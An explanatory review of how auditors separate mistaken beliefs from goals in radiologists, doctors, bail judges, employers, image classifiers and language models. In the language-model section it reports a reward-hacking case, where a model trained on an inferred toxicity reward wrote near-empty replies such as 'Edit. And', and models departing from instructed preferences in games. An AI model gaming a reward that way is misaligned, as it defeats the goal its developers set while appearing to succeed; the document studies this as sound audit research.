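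### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

A judge who detains many defendants may be cautious or may be bad at picking out the risky ones. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) separated caution from lack of skill among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. It used 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is available when the patient arrives, so radiologists at the same hospital see similar patients.

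Here the outcomes are missing for the patients who were treated, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is usually impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. If the radiologist misses pneumonia, the illness usually becomes obvious. The researchers therefore counted a case as missed if the patient went home undiagnosed and was diagnosed with pneumonia within ten days.

In a hypothetical example, two radiologists each see 100 similar patients, ten of whom have pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in eight patients, seven of them correctly, and misses three cases. The second diagnoses it in eleven, six of them correctly, and misses four. If the second were equally skilled and merely more cautious, they would have diagnosed the same kinds of patient as the first, plus a few more, and missed no more than three cases. The second radiologist must therefore be worse at telling who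 has pneumonia.

In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a diagnosis from 6.3% to 11.2%. An analyst who ignored differences in skill would wrongly conclude that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with it.

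To measure skill and goals separately, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist sees an imperfect signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is strong enough. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the true condition. It averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.72 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. Goals varied less. On average, radiologists treated a missed case as 8.07 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with a range from 6.79 to 9.43. By the formula for the biopsy threshold, radiologists with the average ratio would diagnose pneumonia when its probability exceeds about 11%, and the threshold goes from 13% down to 10% across the range of ratios.

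A missed case is much worse than a false alarm, so a radiologist who is often unsure is right to diagnose more patients. A high diagnosis rate can therefore look like excessive caution when it is a sensible response to poor information. In the 2019 estimates, differences in skill explained 44% of the variation in diagnoses and 83% of the variation in outcomes. Requiring all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could make patients worse off, while training could help a good deal.

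For an auditor of beliefs, this study's main weakness is its assumption that each radiologist knows how reliable their own signal is and how common pneumonia is. A radiologist who overestimated the odds of pneumonia would appear unusually averse to missing it. If every radiologist believed the odds were twice their true value, the true average ratio would be about 4, not 8.07. The estimated goals therefore depend on this assumption, but the finding that skill differs does not, since it follows from the pattern of diagnoses and missed cases.

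Measured skill may also partly reflect effort. The more accurate radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent more time on them, so some of the less accurate ones might need lighter workloads rather than more training. The patients of high- and low-diagnosing radiologists differed slightly, but the main results held at the 44 of 104 health care stations where the researchers found no significant imbalance between patients.

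### Tests for heart attacks and blood clots

Two other medical studies examine whom doctors choose to test. In 2016, Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, using records from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. They compared the risk factors that doctors seemed to act on with those that predicted a clot. Doctors varied greatly in how often they ordered scans, and did not focus them on the patients at highest risk. That reduced the share of scans that found a clot by about a third. The researchers calculated that scanning the wrong patients did more harm than scanning too many.

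Chan and colleagues point out that the CT study assumes doctors are equally skilled and differ only in the risk at which they order a scan. If doctors also differ in skill, as the radiologists did, one who scans many patients and finds few clots may have a low threshold or may be poor at judging who is likely to have a clot. An auditor would advise the first doctor to order fewer scans, but the same advice might make the second miss more clots. A 2017 study by Currie and MacLeod made the opposite assumption, that doctors share the same goals but differ in skill. The CT study also lacked the random assignment of patients that made the radiologists comparable.

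In a 2022 study, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer examined emergency doctors' decisions about whether to test patients for a heart attack. They used a computer model to predict each patient's risk and found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. Doctors also failed to test many patients whose risk was predictably high, some of whom went on to suffer serious heart problems or die.

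The usual explanations each account for only one of these errors. A doctor who was paid for each test, or who feared being sued, would test too many people, and a doctor trying to save money would test too few. None of these motives explains why the same doctors would test safe patients and pass over risky ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute the errors to doctors' beliefs, suggesting that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

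They also used a natural experiment. Rambachan says that staffing made stress tests less likely on some days of the week, so similar patients had different chances of being tested depending on when they came in. Comparing these patients supported the same conclusion. The main objection concerns goals. Rambachan notes that studies of this kind usually assume a decision has the same costs and benefits for every patient. But a frail patient may be at high risk of a heart attack and also too weak for the treatment that would follow a positive test. A doctor who doesn't test that patient may have judged the risk correctly and made the right decision.

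### What the decision-maker saw

The most common innocent explanation of an apparent mistake is private information. A judge may detain someone with a clean record because of something that happened in the courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful signs that the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness, though the judge may sincerely regard both as information.

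Outcomes can help to tell them apart. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 20% risk of failing to appear, according to their files, and the judge detains 20 of them. If the judge was reacting to noise, about 20% of the 80 released, or 16 people, should fail to appear. If only eight do, and the rota shows that 20 of the original 100 would have failed to appear, then 12 of the 20 detained would have done so, and the judge must have known something useful that was not in the files.

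The evidence from New York is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that lenient judges' extra releases added about as much crime as randomly chosen releases would have. That suggests judges have little useful private information about borderline cases. But replacing judges entirely with an algorithm made outcomes worse in some of Rambachan's simulations, which he takes as a sign that judges do know things that aren't in the files. Both findings can be true if some judges are better informed than others.

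The medical studies deal with private information in different ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to patients whom doctors had not tested. If doctors had skipped tests because they saw reassuring signs, they should usually have been right, but many of these patients came to harm. The radiologist study counts private information as part of skill, so a radiologist who reads the patient's notes would look the same in the results as one who has a sharper eye. A hospital would need to do different things to bring colleagues up to the standard of each. Abaluck and colleagues assumed that doctors' private information followed a particular statistical distribution, so their estimates depend partly on that assumption.

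Rambachan's test allows for judges having any private information about risk, but not private information that affects their goals. A defendant might, for example, be the only carer for three young children. Childcare makes it harder to get to court, which raises the risk of a missed date. But detention would also do unusual harm, so a humane judge might accept the risk. If the file doesn't mention the children, the auditor sees only a judge releasing a risky defendant while detaining safer ones. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that unrecorded family circumstances could produce a false finding in this way. To check, an auditor would have to record what defendants and their lawyers tell the judge at the hearing.

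## Can an audit tell prejudice from mistaken belief?

Suppose an employer is less likely to hire women than men with the same test scores. The employer may dislike working with women and so hold them to a higher standard, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Or the employer may care only about productivity, but judge individuals partly by what they believe is the average for each sex. This is statistical discrimination, and it is accurate or inaccurate depending on whether the employer is right about the averages. Taste-based discrimination comes from a difference in the employer's utilities for the two groups, while statistical discrimination comes from a difference in the employer's beliefs about them.

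Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, suggest correct statistics as a remedy for false beliefs, and more contact with the group as a remedy for prejudice. Correct statistics would not change the decisions of an employer who already knows them. Better evidence about each applicant might, because the employer would then rely less on averages.

Accurate beliefs about group averages are not always a legal defence. American bail judges may not discriminate by race even when race helps to predict misconduct, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) explain in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. To prove disparate treatment under US law, a plaintiff has to show intent, and statistics alone cannot show it. Disparate impact depends on effects, so an auditor can look for it without knowing anyone's motive. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court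 ruled against the Duke Power Company, which had required a high-school diploma for promotion. The company's motive did not matter, because the rule, though the same for everyone, excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job.

### Why average outcomes mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision, which economists call an outcome test. If a bank makes more profit on loans to Black borrowers than to white ones, it may be demanding more of Black applicants.

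Suppose a judge releases every defendant whose risk of failing to appear is below 25%. In group A, half the defendants have a 5% risk and half have a 60% risk. In group B, half have a 20% risk and half have a 60% risk. The judge releases the safer half of each group, and those released fail to appear 5% of the time in group A and 20% in group B. An auditor using the outcome test would conclude that the judge is harsher on group A, although the judge applies the same 25% standard to everyone.

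This problem is called infra-marginality. Borderline cases reveal a judge's standard, but an average also includes people who were not close to the borderline. The average can also hide favouritism, since a judge who released members of group A below 50% risk and members of group B below 25% would leave exactly the same records.

The problem also arises when risk varies smoothly, as in an example from *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (Williams and Kolter, 2021). A judge demands cash bail from 55% of one group and 35% of another, and the average risk among those who have to pay is 31.1% and 33.5%, respectively. Depending on the distribution of risk, these figures could come from a judge who uses the same threshold for both groups or from one who demands bail from the first group at a lower risk.

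Averages do limit what the threshold can be. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the threshold must be between 5% and 60% for group A and between 20% and 60% for group B, by the same reasoning as in Rambachan's test. These ranges overlap, so the judge may be using the same threshold for both groups.

### Comparing borderline cases

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2023) reviews several researchers' attempts to isolate the borderline cases. In 2001 Knowles and colleagues argued that drivers respond to police searches by carrying contraband less often, until the average driver in a group is as likely to be carrying it as the borderline one. In 2006 Anwar and Fang dropped that assumption and compared police officers of different races.

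Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used the random assignment of bail judges in 2018. Suppose a strict judge and a slightly more lenient one hear similar defendants, with these invented results:

| Share of all defendants of that race | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge: released | 70% | 65% |
| Strict judge: released and failed to appear | 14% | 13% |
| Lenient judge: released | 80% | 75% |
| Lenient judge: released and failed to appear | 17% | 15% |

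The lenient judge released an extra 10% of white defendants, and an extra 3% of white defendants failed to appear, so these borderline defendants failed to appear 30% of the time. The extra Black defendants failed to appear only 20% of the time, so a Black defendant apparently had to be a lower risk than a white one to be released. An auditor comparing averages would miss this difference, because about 20% of the defendants each judge released failed to appear, whether they were Black or white.

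Like many comparisons of judges, this calculation assumes monotonicity. The two judges must also be close enough in strictness for the extra defendants to count as borderline.

Canay and colleagues argue that borderline outcomes need not reveal bias, even if an auditor knew them perfectly, because a judge may care about something the auditor cannot see. One example is the previous section's humane judge, who released a risky defendant for the sake of the children.

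Suppose half the defendants of each race are parents. A judge accepts a risk of up to 30% from parents and up to 15% from everyone else. White parents have a 30% risk and other white defendants 40%. Black parents have a 10% risk and other Black defendants 15%. The borderline defendants are white parents, who fail 30% of the time, and Black defendants without children, who fail 15% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know which defendants are parents would conclude that the judge is biased against Black defendants, although the judge applies the same limits to both races. Showing that parenthood is unrelated to race would not rule out this problem, since parenthood is equally common in both groups here.

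Arnold, Dobbie and Yang responded in 2020 by redefining bias, so that a judge is biased against Black defendants if the borderline white defendant is riskier than the borderline Black one. This makes the test correct by definition, but the judge who is lenient to parents now counts as racially biased. Canay's group objects that the definition compares people who differ in more than race.

They prefer to keep the usual meaning of bias and restrict the model of the judge. The test is valid if each judge has one threshold per race that does not depend on anything missing from the auditor's data. In a bail court, this rules out sympathy for parents, dislike of a defendant's way of speaking, and mistakes about risk that vary with parenthood or speech. The assumption is easier to defend for loan officers, who aim for profit and whose files record much of what they know. It can also be tested, because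 if it is true, the borderline defendants of more lenient judges must be riskier than those of stricter judges.

Even a valid test does not separate prejudice from false belief. In Canay and colleagues' model, the true risk of a judge's borderline defendants is the sum of three things:

borderline risk = perceived cost of detention + (true risk − predicted risk) + taste

All three are in the same units, and a negative taste term means that the judge is more willing to detain that group. Suppose a judge accepts a predicted risk of up to 30% for any defendant but overestimates every Black defendant's risk by ten percentage points. This judge stops releasing Black defendants when their true risk reaches 20%. A judge who predicts risk perfectly but holds Black defendants to a 20% standard out of prejudice does the same. The borderline risks of 30% and 20% in the table fit both mistaken belief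 and prejudice.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang suspected false belief. According to Bohren's group, they argued that misconduct among borderline defendants was distributed as expected if judges held a particular kind of false stereotype about Black defendants. That inference depends on the theory of stereotypes being right. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (2021) avoids choosing between the two explanations by defining bias as any departure from accurate statistical discrimination, which covers both prejudice ("taste") and false belief. It adds that the full pattern of borderline outcomes can rule out the standard taste-based explanation.

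Williams and Kolter tried to estimate judges' values directly. They collected 89,751 court dockets from 2016 to 2019 in two Pennsylvania counties and modelled the 50 most active magistrates. In the model, a magistrate demands cash bail when the expected harm of a missed court date exceeds the harm of demanding bail, and the magistrate may weigh these harms differently by race. Nearly all the magistrates were more willing to demand cash bail from Black defendants than from white defendants who were equally likely to miss court. But the model uses the defendants' estimated risk as the magistrate's belief, so a magistrate who overestimated the risk of Black defendants would appear to weigh the harms differently by race.

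### Measuring a disparity without its motive

In 2022 Arnold, Dobbie and Hull asked whether judges release white and Black defendants at different rates when both would behave the same way if released. They could answer this without a model of the judge. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. Their data covered 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges, and came from the same court system that Rambachan studied.

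To answer it, they needed to know how many defendants of each race would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. No judge releases everyone, but some come close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. The table applies their main estimate to the city's overall figures.

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
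|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate among those who would | 59% | 53% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 86% | 82% |

Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants in both of the last two rows. The average of the two gaps, weighted by how common misconduct is, is about 4.7 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of 7.2. After adjusting for differences between courtrooms and shifts, Arnold and colleagues put the raw gap at 6.8 points and attributed 4.2 of them (62%) to disparate impact and the rest to differences in risk. They estimated that 87% of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

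The extrapolation is the least certain part, but the main conclusion would hold even if the extrapolation were far off. If the white figure of 346 is right, the Black figure would have to be 516 instead of 436 for the disparity to disappear. Two other ways of extending the trend gave a larger disparity, of 5.4 points.

The researchers chose not to compare defendants with similar criminal records. If the police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who relies on past arrests will detain more Black defendants than their behaviour justifies, and comparing people with equal records would hide this. Adjusting for records and charges reduced the estimated disparity by 17%.

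An auditor could use these estimates to reduce the disparity without knowing why it exists. In a simulation, setting release quotas by race for the judges with the largest disparities cut the average disparity by 36%.

To investigate motives, they had to add a model of the judge, which resembles the restricted model that Canay and colleagues recommend. They found evidence of both racial bias and accurate statistical discrimination. Judges also had less precise information about Black defendants, which reduced the disparity because these judges release most people, including most defendants they know little about. "Racial bias" in this study includes both prejudice and inaccurate stereotypes, so the model does not separate them either.

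### How a false belief passes for a taste

Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether the cause was taste or belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate. In the version of the review published in 2025, the share that tested accuracy is still below 7%.

Their theory shows why this matters. Suppose an employer estimates an applicant's productivity by weighting a test score at 80% and the average productivity of the applicant's group at 20%. The employer hires men whose estimated productivity is at least 6. Men's productivity averages 5, so a man needs a score of 6.25, since 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. The auditor sees that women need a score of 6.75 and knows that their productivity actually averages 4.5.

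An unprejudiced employer with accurate beliefs would require a score of 6.375 from women, so accurate statistical discrimination explains only a quarter of the gap. The explanation for the rest depends on what the employer believes.

| Employer's belief about women's average | Estimated productivity of a woman who scores 6.75 | Extra productivity demanded of women |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | none |
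| 4.5 (the truth) | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

An auditor who assumes the employer's beliefs are accurate will report a prejudice worth 0.3 units. If the employer thinks women average 3, there is no prejudice. If the employer thinks men and women are equally productive, the prejudice is stronger than the auditor reports.

One way to tell prejudice from belief is to give the employer more test scores for each applicant. With ten scores instead of one, the group average hardly affects the employer's estimate. The employer who underrates women but has no prejudice would then require an average score only 0.05 points higher from women than from men, while the prejudiced employer with accurate beliefs would still require 0.32 points more. The extra scores do not show whether the employer's beliefs are accurate. The added evidence must also be of the same kind, because the employer may think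 that another kind, such as a school record, is more informative for one sex than the other.

### Asking employers, then correcting them

Bohren's group tested the theory with an online hiring experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 math questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 profiles, which included sex, nationality and age but no scores, and offered a wage for each worker. An employer who hired someone earned one cent per correct answer, minus the wage. The researchers then asked the employers how well they thought each group had done.

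| Average gap | Men minus women | Indians minus Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offered (cents) | 1.05 | 2.14 |
| Actual correct answers | 3.32 | −0.65 |
| Correct answers employers expected | 1.89 | 2.72 |

Employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians because they expected Indians to do much better, although Americans actually did slightly better. An auditor who compared wages only with actual performance would conclude that employers were prejudiced against Americans. If anything, employers offered Indians slightly less than their expectations justified. The same auditor would also find a prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents, because men's pay advantage was much smaller than their performance advantage. Accounting for employers' beliefs reduces that figure to 0.84 cents.

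Similar wages can also hide different expectations. Employers offered workers under 33 about half a cent more than older workers, a gap that could easily be due to chance, but they expected the younger workers to get 1.84 more answers right.

The part of the wage gap that beliefs don't account for may have causes other than prejudice. The calculation assumes that an employer who expects one more correct answer offers one more cent, but a cautious employer might offer less. Individual employers' beliefs about a group were also only weakly correlated with the wages they offered it (0.10 to 0.15), though beliefs fit the average nationality gap much better. Since the employers stated their beliefs after setting wages, they could have been justifying their offers, although paying some of them for accuracy made almost no difference to their answers.

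Next, the researchers told the employers how each group had actually performed and asked for ten more offers. Indian workers' advantage halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 cents to about 1.69, because employers had underestimated the difference in scores. The change in the gender gap is less certain statistically, but it is what we would expect if employers believed the figures. Correcting false beliefs therefore may not reduce inequality.

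Bohren and colleagues argue that correcting people's beliefs can also expose those that serve as a cover for prejudice, because people who hold them will not change their behaviour when shown the facts. Unchanged behaviour is a reasonable sign of prejudice but not proof, since someone may ignore a statistic because they distrust its source. The researchers did not ask employers about their beliefs again after the correction, so they could not check whether employers had accepted the figures. Some employers may also have changed their offers because they guessed what the experimenters wanted.

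Outside the laboratory, the correct figures may not exist. Bohren's group cites evidence that police officers recording drivers' speeds are more likely to understate a white driver's speed than a minority driver's. An auditor who used those records to correct someone's beliefs about who drives fastest would teach them another false belief.

### Automated decisions

An auditor of an automated risk tool can often examine the predicted risk separately from the threshold for action. A stricter threshold for one group corresponds to a taste, while predictions that are systematically too high for that group correspond to a false belief. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, choosing the threshold is a value judgement that the data cannot settle.

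Checking the predictions still requires outcomes for people the court detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extend their bail method to this problem in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They show that the auditor needs only four quantities, two for each race: the share of defendants who would behave well if released, and how closely the algorithm's recommendations track whether a defendant would do so.

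Removing a group label from the data does not guarantee accurate predictions for that group. Risk tools do not use race, but most use age, and Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite evidence that a tool which ignores sex can overestimate women's risk of reoffending, because it treats them like men with similar records. Applying the same threshold to everyone could then still lead to the detention of women who would have been released if the tool had predicted their risk correctly.

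## What have such audits found about classifiers and language models?

An auditor has to infer both the beliefs and the goals of a judge. Classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, are easier to audit in one respect, because their developers choose the goal and write it down. The developers train the program to minimize a number called the loss, which is a utility with the sign reversed. An auditor with access to the training process can change the goal, retrain the program and see what it does differently. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, did this with a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays.

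### One network, three goals

The network gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1. The researchers used 112,120 X-rays, of which 1.27% had a pneumonia label. The loss for each X-ray was

−w × log(score) with a pneumonia label

−(1 − w) × log(1 − score) without one

A higher weight w penalizes the network more for giving a low score to a patient with pneumonia. The researchers used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. At each weight, they trained the network 400 times and averaged the scores, because training is partly random.

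They first tested whether the scores made the best use of whatever the network had picked up from the X-rays. This is the "no improving action switches" condition again, with scores as the actions. If the network's evidence puts the probability of pneumonia at p, the score that minimises the expected loss is not p. Its odds are

score ÷ (1 − score) = [w ÷ (1 − w)] × [p ÷ (1 − p)]

With w = 0.99, the first factor is 99, so an X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 50%. The score is an action, and an auditor who knows w can work back from it to the belief. An auditor who took the score itself for a belief would wrongly conclude that the network greatly overestimates the risk. At all three weights, pneumonia was about as common among X-rays with a given score as the formula predicts, so the network passed this test.

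The second test concerned what the networks had learned. If training picks, from a fixed set of ways to read an X-ray, the one with the lowest loss, then the network trained at each weight should do at least as well on its own loss as the other two networks do. Before comparing them, the researchers converted every network's scores into the best scores for the loss in question, so that the comparison would reflect only differences in what the networks had learned.

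| Average loss × 100, measured with | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| w = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| w = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The network trained at 0.7 had the lowest loss in every comparison. Caplin and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that training simply minimises the loss (p = 0.001). A hospital that cared about the 0.99 loss would do better to train at 0.7 and convert the scores afterwards, although this would reduce the loss by only about 0.4%.

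Their alternative is costly learning, the theory that also allows people to be less accurate when less is at stake. The network acts as if it were penalised for some ways of reading an X-ray, though its developers wrote no such penalty into the loss. The penalty need not reflect computing time. Computer scientists similarly suspect that training favours simple solutions even when nothing in the loss rewards simplicity. Errors on X-rays without pneumonia, which make up nearly 99% of the X-rays, count for more at w = 0.7 than at 0.99. This may be why the network learns as if more effort were worthwhile at 0.7.

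The theory narrowly passes its test. If the network trained at 0.9 had learned what the one trained at 0.7 did, its loss would have been 2.529 hundred-thousandths lower. The learning cost must therefore be at least 2.529 higher for what the 0.7 network learned, because otherwise training at 0.9 would have led to the same learning. If the 0.7 network had learned only what the 0.9 network did, its loss would have been 2.548 higher, so the extra cost cannot be more than 2.548. A cost between those limits exists, but when the researchers repeatedly redrew the sample of X-rays at random, a suitable set of costs existed in only 53% of the samples. In the theory's favour, they note that it would have failed if the three networks had matched the three losses in any other order.

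So even an auditor who knows a program's official goal cannot assume the program pursues only that goal. The study also treats the pneumonia labels as the truth, though a computer generated them, so strictly speaking, the network's "belief" is the probability that an X-ray carries the label.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) had earlier also treated image classifiers as rationally inattentive decision-makers. They assumed, according to Caplin and colleagues, that each classifier had a hidden utility for correct and incorrect predictions, which the analyst had to infer. This assumption suits an auditor without access to the training process. But when both the utility and the cost of learning are unknown, more explanations fit the same predictions.

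### A reward for a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. Outsiders seldom know exactly what the reward was. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the goals of such training from models' responses. The same group's next paper, *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), credits the first with uncovering inconsistent preferences, but says that it estimated the reward without dealing with the many other rewards that could fit the responses.

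The new method has three stages. In the first, the auditor collects pairs of responses to the same prompts, one from a baseline model and one from a version with further training. For their main experiment, the researchers trained the second version themselves, rewarding text that a toxicity classifier rated as harmless. They could therefore check the inferred reward against the real one. Their formula is softmax choice between two options:

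P(trained text preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × [R(trained text) − R(baseline text)]))

R is the reward and α measures consistency. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses internally to represent a text. Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single answer. The inferred reward describes how one model's output differs from another's. "Preferred" is a loose word because neither model chose between the two texts.

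The second stage measures how uncertain the inferred reward is. The researchers divided the pairs into five rounds, used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next, and checked that the posterior narrowed. They also added irrelevant keywords to some prompts to test whether the method would flag the affected responses as too uncertain to judge. Uncertainty about the reward identified these responses with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

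In the third stage, the auditor trains the baseline model on the inferred reward and checks whether the result resembles the version trained on the real reward.

The largest model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The table shows how often the inferred reward gave the higher score to the preferred text. Guessing would be right half the time. The helpfulness experiment treated a separate reward model's judgments as the right answers.

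| | Llama model with 1 billion parameters | Llama model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Helpfulness | 72.5% | 72.9% |

Training the model on the inferred toxicity reward from the second round or later reduced its toxicity about as much as training on the real reward did. With the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing almost nothing. One response to a long, angry prompt was just "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

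An auditor could not rely on accuracy to detect this. Bou and colleagues found an accuracy of 76.0% with a single round of inference and 75.2% with five. A reward can be fairly good at ranking the texts that two models produced and still assign high values to nonsense that neither produced.

### Does a narrower answer mean a correct one?

Bou and colleagues argue that narrowing the posterior resolves much of the ambiguity about the reward. They measure its width by the log-determinant, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. The log-determinant adds up over all the weights, so a large drop can reflect a small change in each one. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers that this model uses to represent text, the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%.

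The comparison is also hard to interpret. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives all at once or in five rounds. If both versions used the same pairs, the difference must come from the researchers' approximation of the posterior or from the extra computation in five rounds. If the single-round version used fewer pairs, the posterior narrowed because the five-round version had more evidence, as it would under almost any model.

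In either case, a narrow posterior shows only that the method has concentrated on a few answers, which may be wrong. The auditor who ignored the doctor's clicking habit was confident and wrong. A linear reward could fail in the same way. It can add points for politeness and for accuracy, but it cannot reward politeness only when the answer is accurate, unless the model's internal representation already has a number for that combination.

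Two of the paper's other reassuring results are weaker than they look. Uncertainty about a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with how unusual the text was compared with the training data, which the researchers take as a sign that the method can detect when its estimates are unreliable. But in a linear model, uncertainty grows more or less automatically as a text's features move away from the average, so much of that correlation comes from the type of model used.

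The other is calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The researchers report a Brier score, the average squared error of a probability, of 0.053 for the smaller model on toxicity. When an answer is wrong, the correct one got a probability below 50%, so the squared error is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of answers wrong, the Brier score must be at least 0.062, so the reported accuracy and Brier score cannot come from the same predictions.

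The method does not model beliefs. Suppose that after training, a model avoids mentioning any religion. It may wrongly predict that readers would take offence, or it may treat the mention itself as bad. In either case, the method infers a low reward for texts that mention religion.

The experiments show that an auditor can recover enough of a known, fairly simple training reward to reproduce its effects. Bou and colleagues go further and say the method can verify what language models are "truly trying to achieve", but to verify that, an auditor would also need evidence about what the model expects its words to do.

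### Preferences and mistakes in the same model

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, infer how a language model plans as well as what it values. Their Preference-Behavior Model assumes that the language model scores each outcome of a game as

m × [(1 − a) × own tokens + a × partner's tokens] − q × (gap between the two) + e × environmental benefit

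The parameters m, q and e are the weights it puts on earnings, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's earnings. Ignoring the sign of q, the three weights add up to one.

Five more numbers describe the model's mistakes: how consistent it is, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it acts at random. The audit uses Bayes' rule to infer these numbers together with the model's preferences, because each can explain the same behaviour. For example, a model that contributes little to a common fund may not care about its partner, or may not have thought about the next round.

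The researchers tested three models with 27 to 31 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model played three games with a scripted partner. Each game lasted up to five rounds, and each player had ten tokens per round. In the public goods game, a token contributed to the common fund earns the two players more than one token in total but returns less than one to the contributor. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose some of what they kept if their combined contributions are too small. In the shared-resource game, they draw on a stock that collapses if they take too much.

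The models also took 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences directly, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing between cash and a donation to an environmental cause. Models without special instructions valued the other person's tokens about as much as their own in these tests, but their inferred concern for the partner in the games was close to zero. They also usually gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the tests.

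Poor planning cannot explain the whole gap, because even in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan for, all three models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. This gap is a problem for proposals to regulate models by their measured preferences. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, suggest estimating those preferences from games with incentives and using the results for disclosure, certification and insurance. But a certificate based on one kind of task might be a poor guide to how a model behaves in another.

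The gap does not prove that the models' goals are inconsistent, though. A model that has the exact rule its partner follows may infer that the partner is a program with no use for money, and so look selfish in the games because of a belief about who receives the tokens. The environment was also represented by a donation or the retirement of real emission permits in the tests, but by a number on a scoreboard in the games.

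### Do models have the preferences they are told to have?

Next, the researchers told the models what to value. They wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about its own earnings and one that cares only about the environment. One persona had no priorities, so only the other 23 had a target to compare against.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource | Direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
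| Correlation between instructed and inferred preferences | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Inferred weight on the environment when it should be 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The method clearly separated very different personas. Those told to care only about their own tokens had an average inferred altruism of 0.05 in the games, and those told to care only about the partner's had 0.93. It was much worse at finer distinctions, inferring 0.47 and 0.48 for personas with instructed weights on earnings of one-third and one-half.

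The 0.42 in the shared-resource game could mean that the models partly ignored their instructions. It may also be that the game is a poor test of the difference between a greedy player and an environmentalist. Taking less from the resource often raises a player's own earnings as well as protecting the stock, so the two would act much the same in many situations.

To test whether the inferred preferences were more than noise, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in situations they had left out of the fitting. They compared their full model with one that kept the preferences at their instructed values and fitted only the mistakes. The full model did better on all six measures in all three games, so the language models departed from their instructions in consistent ways. It also did better than a model that fitted the preferences but assumed almost perfect planning.

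They then fitted the model in one game and used it to predict choices in another. In 15 of 18 transfers, its predictions were correct at least as often as those of a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. The exceptions were both of Qwen's transfers to the shared-resource game and Muse's transfer from that game to the public goods game. For all three language models, fitting in the collective-risk game gave the best predictions in other games.

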